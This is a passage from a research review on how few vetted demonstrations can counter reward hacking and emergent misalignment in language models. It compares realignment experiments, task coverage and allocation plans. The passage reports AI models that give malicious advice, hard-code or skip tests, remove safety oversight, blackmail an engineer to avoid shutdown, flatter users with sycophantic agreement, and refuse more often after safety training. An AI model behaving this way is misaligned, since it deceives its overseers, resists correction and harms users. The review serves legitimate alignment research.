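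In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. One version was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, after the model had started on more selective data. When both were trained on responses written by the earlier version, the later one improved by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. In its best run, the later version improved by 66.5 points, from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run shows what the model could do, but the average is a better guide to what a developer should expect from a single run.

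The number of anchor examples that worked for one model may not suit another, so the developer should run a small trial on the model they plan to train, preferably several times.

### When rewards and demonstrations disagree

The experiment closest in form to the running example adds a few demonstrations to a large RL run. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with known answers and gave it worked solutions to 128 of them, chosen at random. In their method, FEST, the model also attempts those 128 problems, and training makes each worked solution more likely relative to the model's own attempts. This adjustment shrinks as the model comes to favour the worked solution, which helps prevent memorisation.

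This version of FEST averaged 42.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for RL alone. The average fell to 39.9%, barely above RL alone, when the model imitated the 128 solutions without the comparison to its own attempts. The benefit also extended beyond mathematics: on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the same version scored 36.3% and RL alone 34.8%. These are modest improvements in one small Qwen model.

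Careful selection didn't help here, though it had in *s1*. Two other random sets of 128 gave averages of 41.3% and 41.2%, and 257 examples from a curated set gave 41.6%. The choice of demonstrations mattered less, possibly because the model learned mostly from the RL problems. An anchor set can't be chosen at random like this, because it needs cases that distinguish between the readings.

The 128 demonstrated problems made up less than 0.3% of the total but half of each training batch, because every step used all 128 together with 128 of the other problems. Over 600 steps, the model trained on each demonstrated problem 600 times and on each of the others fewer than twice on average. The developer could likewise repeat 100 demonstrations until they made up a large share of training, though the model would then have more opportunity to memorise them.

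FEST can't show whether this would work with faulty graders. Its grader compared each final answer with the known one, so the reward and the demonstrations both favoured correct mathematics. In the running example, the two would sometimes conflict.

In control runs, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem with false answers marked as correct. When the false answer was 929725, which the model didn't learn to produce, its MATH500 score still rose to 64.4%, about the same as with no reward. When it was 4, which the untrained model sometimes gave, the model learned to give it, and the score reached only 57.0%. With the official answer, the score in this comparison was 74.8%. These are single runs, but they suggest that one wrongly graded problem can affect answers to hundreds of others. Even a few exploitable graders may therefore matter when training is efficient enough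 to learn from a few examples.

None of these studies rewarded a model for reading its instructions one way and then used a few examples to teach it another. They found abilities that a model had but wasn't using well, and in most of them no reward favoured the old behaviour. In the running example, further RL on the same graders would keep reinforcing the shortcut, so the odds in favour of "please the grader" would rise again between demonstrations.

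The data-efficiency results therefore make it plausible that 100 examples could be enough to show a capable model what the developer wants. They do not show how many are needed to outweigh a behaviour that reward has strengthened. Experiments that reverse trained misconduct with a few hundred samples provide more direct evidence on that number.

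## How few examples can change a model's conduct

Researchers have trained models to behave badly and then reversed the behavior with a small clean data set. In two such experiments, the model appeared to recover after 120 examples or fewer, about the size of the developer's set.

Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank first.

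### How OpenAI made the misaligned models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect is not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

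The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Under this strict definition, an answer that merely expressed a wish for more power didn't count.

Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when the team trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a full answer to copy. The team took the result as a sign that broad misconduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

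### Recovery after 120 examples

To reverse the misalignment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code, with four examples per step. Within 35 steps the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the count as 30 steps, or 120 examples. The paper itself variously gives the number of examples as 120, 200 and "a few hundred".

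Correct health advice worked nearly as well, bringing the score down to 0.5% after 35 steps even though the original fault was in code. This is encouraging for developers who can't cover every task family.

On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misconduct declined, but some kinds had not returned to normal after 180 steps, about five times as long as the main score took to recover. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misconduct, while data from the same subject does more to undo the original habit. The original habit is the developer's main problem, and twenty vetted summaries of medical notes might make a model pleasant in conversation without stopping it from hard-coding answers to tests.

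### The persona explanation

The researchers attribute both the damage and the recovery to characters the model learned from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They narrowed about 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made them behave better.

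On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. A villain or a sarcastic joker is more likely than a conscientious adviser to give dangerous advice about brakes, so training on such advice strengthens those characters along with their other habits. One experiment supports this directly: when the team artificially activated the toxic persona in the original model, it got better at predicting all the sets of incorrect advice and worse at almost all the correct ones. Correct examples would then work by weakening the toxic persona, which could explain why so few are enough and why their subject hardly matters.

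OpenAI suggests predicting the effects of training by asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on". That question is easy to answer for a demonstration in which the model gives up an easy reward and reports a faulty test, since a cheat would be unlikely to produce it.

Reward hacking fits the account less well. The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that altered, skipped or hard-coded tests, and also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned during RL to hack about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, but they were more likely than their honest counterparts to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when it got in the way of a goal. The toxic persona was more active in the reward-hacking GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, but less active than in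 the broadly misaligned models.

So the measure that recovered after 120 examples would not have detected the fault that an anchor set is meant to fix. The researchers did not try to reverse the reward hacking, and they warn that their result does not show that light fine-tuning can remove every kind of misconduct.

### When the answers are the same length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found an even faster recovery but later doubted it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one that GPT-4o had written. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

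In the first experiment, the misaligned model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the researchers rewrote the data to make each safe answer about as long as the risky answer to the same question, then repeated the experiment. This time the second round of risky advice did misalign the model.

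Length could have distorted the first result in at least two ways. A longer answer contains more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may have the same effect as a much larger number of short ones. The model may also have learned to associate long answers with caution and short ones with recklessness, in which case the safe data changed its style, which in turn changed its conduct. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

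According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappears after the control. The clearest result of the experiments is that the recovery was less durable than it had seemed. The paper gives no new count of examples to compare with the original 40. The team used one model and mainly one data set, although they saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

This weakens the OpenAI result but doesn't overturn it. Wang and colleagues describe no control for length, but in their main test they replaced insecure code with secure code written for the same kind of request, so the two sets probably looked much alike. The objection applies more strongly to the test with health advice, which moved the model from writing code to answering questions in prose. The misalignment prompts also call for prose answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at giving ordinary answers. A developer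 whose vetted demonstrations are longer and more careful than the rest of the data would face the same ambiguity, so tests of an anchor set need their own control for length.

### Twelve sources of misconduct and twelve remedies

Results are more consistent with much larger clean sets. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations had its own prompts, and each prompt had a good and a bad answer. They misaligned a model by training it on the bad answers from one combination, then retrained it on the good answers from the same or another combination. They repeated this for all 144 pairings on three models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

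Most of the sets of clean examples reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever had caused it. For example, good summaries of sports articles could repair a model that had learned to give bad medical advice. The misalignment had spread less evenly across tasks than the repair did, and was usually worst on the task the model had trained on.

The grid is good evidence that the source of the clean data matters little. It doesn't show that 100 examples, the most the developer can vet, would be enough, because each clean set contained 4,100. The researchers also measured recovery on 240 general prompts covering 29 subjects. As in the OpenAI experiment, a low score on these prompts doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the particular habit it was trained to have.

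### Traces of earlier training

A clean set may work quickly because the model has behaved well before. Huang, Chen and Dong tested this in three stages in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). In their safety experiment, they trained models on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers until the safety rate had returned to its starting level, then on safe answers again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became safe in the third, which the researchers call the rehearsal priming effect.

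Every model began the third stage with the same safety rate to within half a percentage point. The earlier training therefore didn't show in the models' behaviour, but it did show in the probabilities they assigned to the original safe answers. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per token was about 25% in the model that had never seen those answers and about 35% in the model that had trained on them for 1,024 steps and then had the behaviour trained away.

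The effect also works in the other direction. With the emergent misalignment data, the researchers trained the model on bad advice in the first and third stages and good advice in the second. More training on bad advice in the first stage made the misconduct return faster in the third. If a developer lets a model learn to hack and then corrects it with an anchor set, another round of RL on the same graders could bring the hacking back faster than the model first learned it.

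Huang and colleagues also derive a formula for how fast conduct changes during supervised fine-tuning. In its simplest form, for a model that answers with a single token, it is

ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ (a − b) · p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ² ].

Here S is the probability of a good answer and η is the learning rate. The vector a gives the probabilities of the model's answers when it answers well, b gives them when it answers badly, and p gives their frequencies in the new training data. The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is large when the new data resemble the good answers the model already tends to give. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current behaviour. A sum of squared probabilities is largest when the answers are all alike, so training easily moves a model away from a narrow set of bad answers it has learned.

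In an invented example, a model answers well 20% of the time, with its good answers spread evenly over ten possibilities and its bad answers over two. If the clean data match the good answers, the driving force is 0.1 and the rebound force is 0.38. Nearly four-fifths of the recovery would come from the instability of the bad conduct, and the rest from the content of the clean examples. This may partly explain why unrelated data worked in the other experiments.

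Good conduct that a model learns from uniform examples can be unstable in the same way. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues taught models safety from four sets of answers, ranging from a single repeated refusal to answers in ten different styles. The models taught from the more uniform sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A hundred demonstrations that all handle a faulty test in the same words could have the same weakness.

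The formula assumes that each training step is small and that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable. The simple version also ignores any influence of one answer on another. The researchers could not measure the two forces in a full language model, so their experiments show only that the general predictions hold for supervised fine-tuning of models with up to eight billion parameters.

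### Recalling good conduct or learning it

GPT-4o had extensive training in good conduct before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, so the 120 examples may have restored that conduct and taught the model very little. Askin and colleagues found similar evidence when they had a teacher model guide a student's training on general prompts, either by writing answers for the student to copy or by scoring the student's own answers. An aligned teacher restored a misaligned student almost completely, but a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misconduct to an aligned student. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference.

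OpenAI's results with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version trained to answer every request, also suggest that clean data does not reliably remove a fault that comes from a model's original training. The model had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with everyday problems. Fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people raised the score to as much as three times that level, though the misconduct stayed in the same few areas. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by GPT-4o lowered the score or left it about the same.

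But safety training can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues used base models that had been through pretraining and light instruction-following training, but the researchers had given them no safety training. These models also lost their emergent misalignment within a few steps of training on good advice. They may have been returning to the ordinary helpfulness they had learned in those earlier stages, which would still be a kind of recall.

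Artificial data allow a cleaner test because the researchers control everything the model has seen. Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on tasks that each have two valid answers. In one task, the model reads a sequence and gives either the first item that appears once or the first that appears more than once. Pretraining included both kinds of answer, and 3,000 further training steps taught the model always to give the first kind. Ten more steps, on 160 examples from one of five domains, then made it give the second kind 84% to 93% of the time in all five.

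This is close to what an anchor set has to do, because the instruction stays the same and a small number of examples changes which of two known readings the model applies. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers varied how often the second kind of answer appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100% of examples. This made little difference to how widely the new behaviour spread on the easiest task, but on the hardest task, its rate in cells outside the fine-tuning data rose from about 7% to 15%. Familiarity seems to help most where the reading is difficult. The researchers did not test a reading that was missing from pretraining.

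The formula suggests that the model would be slow to learn such a reading. If the model almost never gives the intended answer, the factor S(1 − S) is close to zero. All else equal, conduct that appears in one answer in a thousand would at first change 160 times more slowly than conduct that appears in one in five, although the change would speed up as good answers became more common. The driving force could also be small, because the demonstrations would not resemble anything the model already does.

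Before paying for any vetting, the developer can check whether the model is already capable of the right conduct by stating the intended reading of the instructions in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows it. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, GPT-5 almost always did so when told to report flawed tests. For a model like that, the vetted demonstrations only have to make the conduct the default, and a hundred is a reasonable first attempt.

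The realignment experiments offer little guidance on how many examples a model will need if it still misreads the task after a full explanation. This could happen with a convention peculiar to one company, such as a rule about when an engineer may override a test without asking. OpenAI's 120 examples would be a poor basis for an estimate, since they restored conduct that GPT-4o had shown before.

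Even for familiar conduct, 120 examples may be too few, because in all these experiments the bad training ended before the clean training began. The developer would still be training with faulty graders, and keeping a model's conduct good under that pressure is a different task from repairing it afterwards.

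## Which kinds of task to cover, and how far the effect carries

The developer still has to choose between giving each of the 20 task families five demonstrations and giving five families 20 each. Concentrating them makes sense if good conduct learned in one family carries over to the others, for example from bug fixing to medical summaries. If it doesn't, the model has only faulty graders to learn from in the other 15 families.

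Experiments have produced different results on how far the effect carries. With a few hundred good examples, the benefit was mostly limited to subjects close to those in the examples. But in a larger experiment at OpenAI, rewarding good conduct only in conversations about health also made a model less likely to cheat on coding tasks.

### Small sets with a short reach

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of using a small set of good examples to stop a model from generalizing wrongly from the rest of its training data. The good examples made up less than a quarter of the data and did not cover every situation in which bad behavior might appear. The developer's 100 demonstrations would also miss some situations, and would make up a much smaller share of the data.

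In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The advice stood in for behavior that is useful in one narrow setting and dangerous outside it, so they wanted the model to keep giving the bad advice but behave well on everything else. Their set of good examples contained about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The second experiment is closer to the anchor-set problem. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on questions about greatest common divisors. In some, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. Training improved the model's arithmetic but also made it sycophantic: it more often confirmed users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. The effect was stronger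 in mathematics than in questions about capital cities or medicine. Every arithmetic example fit both "give the right answer" and "agree with the user". The good set consisted of conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city, so it distinguished the two rules only in geography.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the good examples to the training data, with or without extra weight | No gain in the medical experiment without extra weight; with it, better general conduct but worse performance on the task |
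| KL penalty | Keeps the model's output probabilities on the good examples close to the original model's | One of the two best trade-offs in the medical experiment, promising in the arithmetic one |
| Preference training (DPO) | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | The other of the two best in the medical experiment |
| Representation constraint | Keeps the model's internal activity on the good examples close to the original's | Promising in the arithmetic experiment |
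| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would also affect the good examples | Best trade-off in the arithmetic experiment |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts the weight changes to directions that earlier alignment training took | Weaker than other methods in both |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the good examples through separate weight changes | Poor |

Mixing, the method most people would try first, slightly worsened general conduct in the medical experiment. The model learned the 300 answers without learning what they had in common. This was partly because the data came from answer pairs in which the preferred answer only had to be better than the other one, and some preferred answers were not very good. A more varied safety set worked better when mixed in. But using the same weak examples with a KL penalty produced a clear benefit, so how far an anchor set's effect carries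 depends on the training method as well as the set's contents.

In the arithmetic experiment, results varied so much across six training runs that the ranking of methods is uncertain. The finding about subject matter is more useful to the developer. Corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from being sycophantic on that subject, but good examples from more distant subjects did not. Azarbal and colleagues add that closeness in meaning helped predict whether a good set would work, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The finding fits the problem of the third reading, "do what was asked in coding, please the grader elsewhere", because a model can learn to correct people about capitals and still agree with their mistakes in arithmetic.

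### One trigger word and five

The same researchers built a toy version of the problem to see how protection spreads. They taught a Gemma model to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, including animals, foods, positive emotions, negative emotions and random character strings. The model learned the rule perfectly, including for new points and words.

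They then fine-tuned the model on nine positive-emotion words whose colours had changed, with 20 data points for each word. The model learned the new colours but applied the change far too widely, so its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

To fix this, the researchers added one word from another category, again with 20 examples. The model gave the right colours for that word, but in most categories it still failed on other words from the same category. When they added five words from one category, or 100 examples in all, accuracy in that category rose. When those words were objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy also began to improve in categories that the new data had left out.

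In the random-string category, a single word recovered much of the accuracy lost on the other words. Negative emotions were the hardest category to repair, and improvements there rarely carried over to other categories. This is probably because negative emotions are close in meaning to the positive emotions that caused the damage, while random strings are far from them. If this holds for real tasks, the task families most similar to a badly graded one will need the most demonstrations.

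The toy setup favors the good examples, since its repair set had 100 examples against 180 harmful ones, while the developer has 100 against 10,000 tasks. A more reliable finding is that 20 variations on one case have about as much effect as one case.

### Judging instructions or preferring familiar text

In an older study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined whether people could train a model on examples they were sure of and rely on it to generalise to the rest. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses is better. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of tasks.

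Many of the results looked excellent. A 30-billion-parameter model that had learned to judge Python programs answered about 84% of US history questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then wrote tests that separated following the instruction from things that usually go with it. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to reply in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient reply higher. They also tended to score accurate answers higher when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

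The large model was right 66% of the time on average across all the tests. It agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks the response to which the original model assigns the higher probability. So it had apparently learned something closer to "prefer responses that resemble familiar text" than to "prefer responses that follow the instruction". Larger models did better on the ordinary transfers but no better, on average, on the tests that distinguished these two preferences.

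These models are old, and they judged responses instead of writing them. The training examples were also ordinary ones, not chosen to rule out rival readings, so the study doesn't show that a well-chosen set would fail. It does show that a developer could mistake a score like the 84% on history questions for success, because a model that performs well in a task family the examples don't cover may be following a rival reading that happens to work there.

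### From chat to tools

Task families can differ in form as well as subject. In some, the model only writes a reply, and in others it uses tools and takes many steps. Anthropic found out by accident that this difference matters. Nearly all the safety data it used to train Claude 4 was ordinary chat. In tests where the model acted on its own in a fictional company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was safety training that had been enough for chat but not for work with tools.

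Training on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to the one in the test lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Better-written responses to the same kind of situation lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

In one set of chat conversations, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of close copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on close copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

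Chat examples can change how a model acts with tools, even though Anthropic's earlier chat data had not. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice in them. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct stayed at 19%. Adding unused tool definitions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, which suggests that a simple change of format can make existing data work on more kinds of task. The advice set was about 40 times as long as 100 demonstrations of the length used in *LIMA*, so it is weak evidence that a handful of chat examples would prevent misconduct across a family of coding tasks.

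### Rewarding good conduct in a twentieth of the training

The strongest evidence that the effect carries far comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The paper describes an RL run in which 5% of the data rewarded good conduct and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. It compares the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

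A language model wrote the conversations for the 5%. Each paired one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of 12 subjects, such as law, engineering or creative writing. The researchers asked for hard cases in which plain helpfulness or a flat refusal would not be enough. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and the good answer avoids a risky update of the whole fleet. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward.

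On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Those evaluations included tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice, and many came from outside OpenAI. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

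Two further runs tested how far the effect carries between subjects:

- In the first, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. Its score for avoiding hacks on coding tasks with impossible tests rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
- In the second, the 5% left out health and science altogether. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, by about as much as the model that had trained on all 12 subjects.

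Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the health-only result initially surprised them. It is the clearest evidence that protection can extend beyond the subject of the demonstrations, because medical conversations and impossible unit tests have almost nothing in common on the surface.

In a control run, the researchers kept the conversations from all 12 subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, whereas seven had with the original reward. The benefit therefore came from rewarding the right response to a hard case, not from the subject matter alone.

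Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. The model trained on all 12 subjects refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, the model trained on all 12 subjects still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The results for reward hacking are less consistent than the headline figures suggest. The same model improved a good deal on the main evaluation of impossible coding tasks. But in separate tests of whether a monitor could spot misconduct, it misbehaved on 47.3% of such tasks, hardly less than the comparison model's 49.7%. An anchor set specifically targets reward hacking, so the developer shouldn't assume that higher average alignment scores mean much less cheating.

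The intervention also differs from an anchor set. The data were synthetic, and no person had checked each conversation. The model learned from its own graded attempts instead of copying fixed demonstrations. The good data also made up 5% of a large RL run, which is far more than a handful of examples. For the developer, 5% would mean about 500 examples, each with a trustworthy grader. In one respect, the experiment is closer to an anchor set than the realignment studies were, because the good 5% ran alongside the rest of the training instead of after it. But Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how often the graders in the other 95% rewarded cheating, so we don't know how strongly the rest of the training encouraged it.

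### More kinds of task or more examples of each

Research on ordinary skills has compared variety with depth more directly, usually by fixing the total number of examples. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters, such as changing "iss" to "art" in "mississippi". Every training set had a million examples, but the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, however many examples of each rule they had seen, but models trained on more than 1,000 applied new rules well.

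Variety within a narrow area was not enough. When all the rules involved highly regular strings, such as long runs of repeated letters, models trained on 500 rules or fewer could not handle less regular strings. Similarly, a large set of coding tasks may not prepare a model to work with medical notes.

The thresholds, which would require hundreds of families, don't apply to the developer because those models started with no knowledge of language, while the developer's model already follows instructions. A wider range of rules also improved performance on new rules when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, on 50,000 algebra examples.

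The robotics study *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) used numbers closer to the developer's, with training sets that included 36 demonstrations of 12 tasks and 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks. When the researchers spread a fixed number of demonstrations over more tasks, both of their learning methods did better on unseen tasks, but on the training tasks one method improved and the other got worse. Spreading demonstrations more widely can therefore worsen performance on the task families that the developer does cover.

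Training language models on more kinds of task sometimes brings only tiny gains. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained with RL on ten kinds of optimisation problem averaged 53.6 on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for one trained on three kinds. The ten-task model had less than a third as much data per task, so variety made up for the smaller amount of data on each, but a 0.6-point difference is hardly a reason to prefer it.

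The largest study suggests that the best mix of tasks depends on how many there are. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple on different selections from 458,752 synthetic tasks. Each task used the tools of one of 64 invented apps, such as a shop or a messaging service. As the total number of tasks grew, adding apps became more valuable than adding tasks to existing apps. Repeating a task with different data in the app's database also became more valuable.

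That study implies that depth matters relatively more when the total is small, and 100 is very small by its standards. Like the others in this group, it measured skill rather than conduct. These studies support covering many families, but they give no reason to cut each family to a single demonstration.

### Easy examples and hard tasks

People can vet an easy task faster and with fewer mistakes, so it would help if honest conduct on easy tasks carried over to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this for accuracy. They compared a model's score on hard questions after it learned from easy examples, from hard examples or from none:

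share of gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

If a hypothetical model scored 50% on hard questions with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. In experiments on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of this gap. They could work better than hard examples when the hard ones were more expensive or more likely to have wrong labels. Some of the experiments used only eight or ten examples in a prompt.

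*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using the results of many models instead of human judgements such as school grade. Transfer weakened as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Hase and colleagues also found signs of a decline when the gap was large. Relying on transfer to harder tasks seems fairly safe only when the step up in difficulty is short.

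A mixture of tasks is the natural response. In *Learning from Less* (2026), RL on 100 problems of mixed difficulty remained stable, and training on varied data needed about a fifth as many examples as training on uniform data. Hard tasks are also useful in an anchor set because a model has little to gain from a shortcut when the honest solution is easy, so easy demonstrations may never show it giving up an advantage to solve a task honestly.

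### Why the results differ

The OpenAI run and the arithmetic experiment differ in so many ways that no single explanation is certain. One difference is the range of behavior in the good data. Corrections about capital cities all show the same habit, which a model can learn as something specific to geography questions. Good answers to hard medical questions require honesty, caution and attention to what the user needs, and a narrow rule that covers all of them is harder to find. The advice conversations at Anthropic were similarly broad, and their effect carried over to tool use.

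The amount of data and the size of the model may matter as much as the kinds of task covered. Azarbal and colleagues trained models with two to eight billion parameters on a few hundred examples. OpenAI used a twentieth of a full RL run on a much more capable model, which may already connect honesty in medicine with honesty in code.

How far the effect carries probably also depends on the type of fault. As in OpenAI's earlier attempt to repair its insecure-code model with health advice, general good character seems to carry over to new tasks more than the correction of a particular habit does. The health-only run is a partial exception because it reduced hacking on code, although the model still hacked a lot, with a score of 0.400.

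The developer's plan is similar in size to the experiments where the effect carried only a short way, but it uses RL on a capable model, as did the experiments where the effect carried far. That second similarity alone is not enough reason to leave 15 task families uncovered.

### Dividing 100 examples among 20 families

A rough calculation shows how much transfer the concentrated plan needs. Let g₅ and g₂₀ be the reductions in hacking that five and 20 demonstrations produce in their own family, and let r be the share of that benefit that reaches a family with none. With 20 demonstrations in each of five families, the average reduction over all 20 families is

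(5 · g₂₀ + 15 · r · g₂₀) / 20 = g₂₀ · (1 + 3r) / 4.

With five in every family, it is simply g₅. The even split is better whenever g₅/g₂₀ is greater than (1 + 3r)/4:

| Share of the benefit that reaches an uncovered family | How effective five demonstrations must be, compared with 20 |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 25% |
| 25% | More than 44% |
| 50% | More than 63% |
| 75% | More than 81% |

If half the benefit carries over, five demonstrations need only be about two-thirds as effective as 20. That seems likely if all five separate the intended reading from its rivals, since the first few such demonstrations shift the odds the most. The calculation also slightly understates the benefit of the even split, because it ignores any help that each family gets from the other 95 demonstrations.

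The even split fails if five demonstrations are too few to have any effect, just as a single trigger word had no effect in the toy experiment. It also leaves no family for measuring transfer. The developer can deal with both problems by allocating the demonstrations in two stages.

In the first stage, the developer vets 80 demonstrations, five for each of 16 task families. Of the four families left out, two should closely resemble covered ones and two should not. Families can differ in subject, in whether their tasks involve tool use or chat, and in how they are graded, since a grader that counts key terms has a different loophole from one that runs tests. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters most for reward hacking, so the covered families should vary in all of them.

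The developer then runs a short trial and measures hacking in all 20 families. The results determine where the last 20 demonstrations go:

- If hacking falls about as much in the four left-out families as in the others, the effect carries, and the 20 should go to whichever families still have the most hacking. These may well be close relatives of the worst-graded ones.
- If hacking falls only in the covered families, each of the four left-out families should get five.
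- If it falls in the two left-out families with close relatives but not in the other two, those other two should get ten each.
- If it hardly falls anywhere, a different split won't help. The developer needs more demonstrations, a better training method or better graders.

Running the trial on a smaller model could reduce compute costs. In the GENIES experiments, the pattern of successes and failures across the 69 transfers was similar in models of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.90 between the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions. Clymer and colleagues caution that their models were all within a factor of about ten in size. A small model is therefore a reasonable guide to which task families need demonstrations, though it predicts poorly how many the large model will need.

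The five demonstrations in each family should be different cases, with different instructions and different ways to cheat. One or two can be easy, but at least one should be about as hard as the hardest tasks in the family.

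## Vetting the demonstrations and what it costs

After the developer chooses which families to cover, people have to write and check the demonstrations. With five demonstrations per family, one that takes an unnoticed shortcut makes up a fifth of the vetted evidence about that family, so the checks need to be stricter than for ordinary training data.

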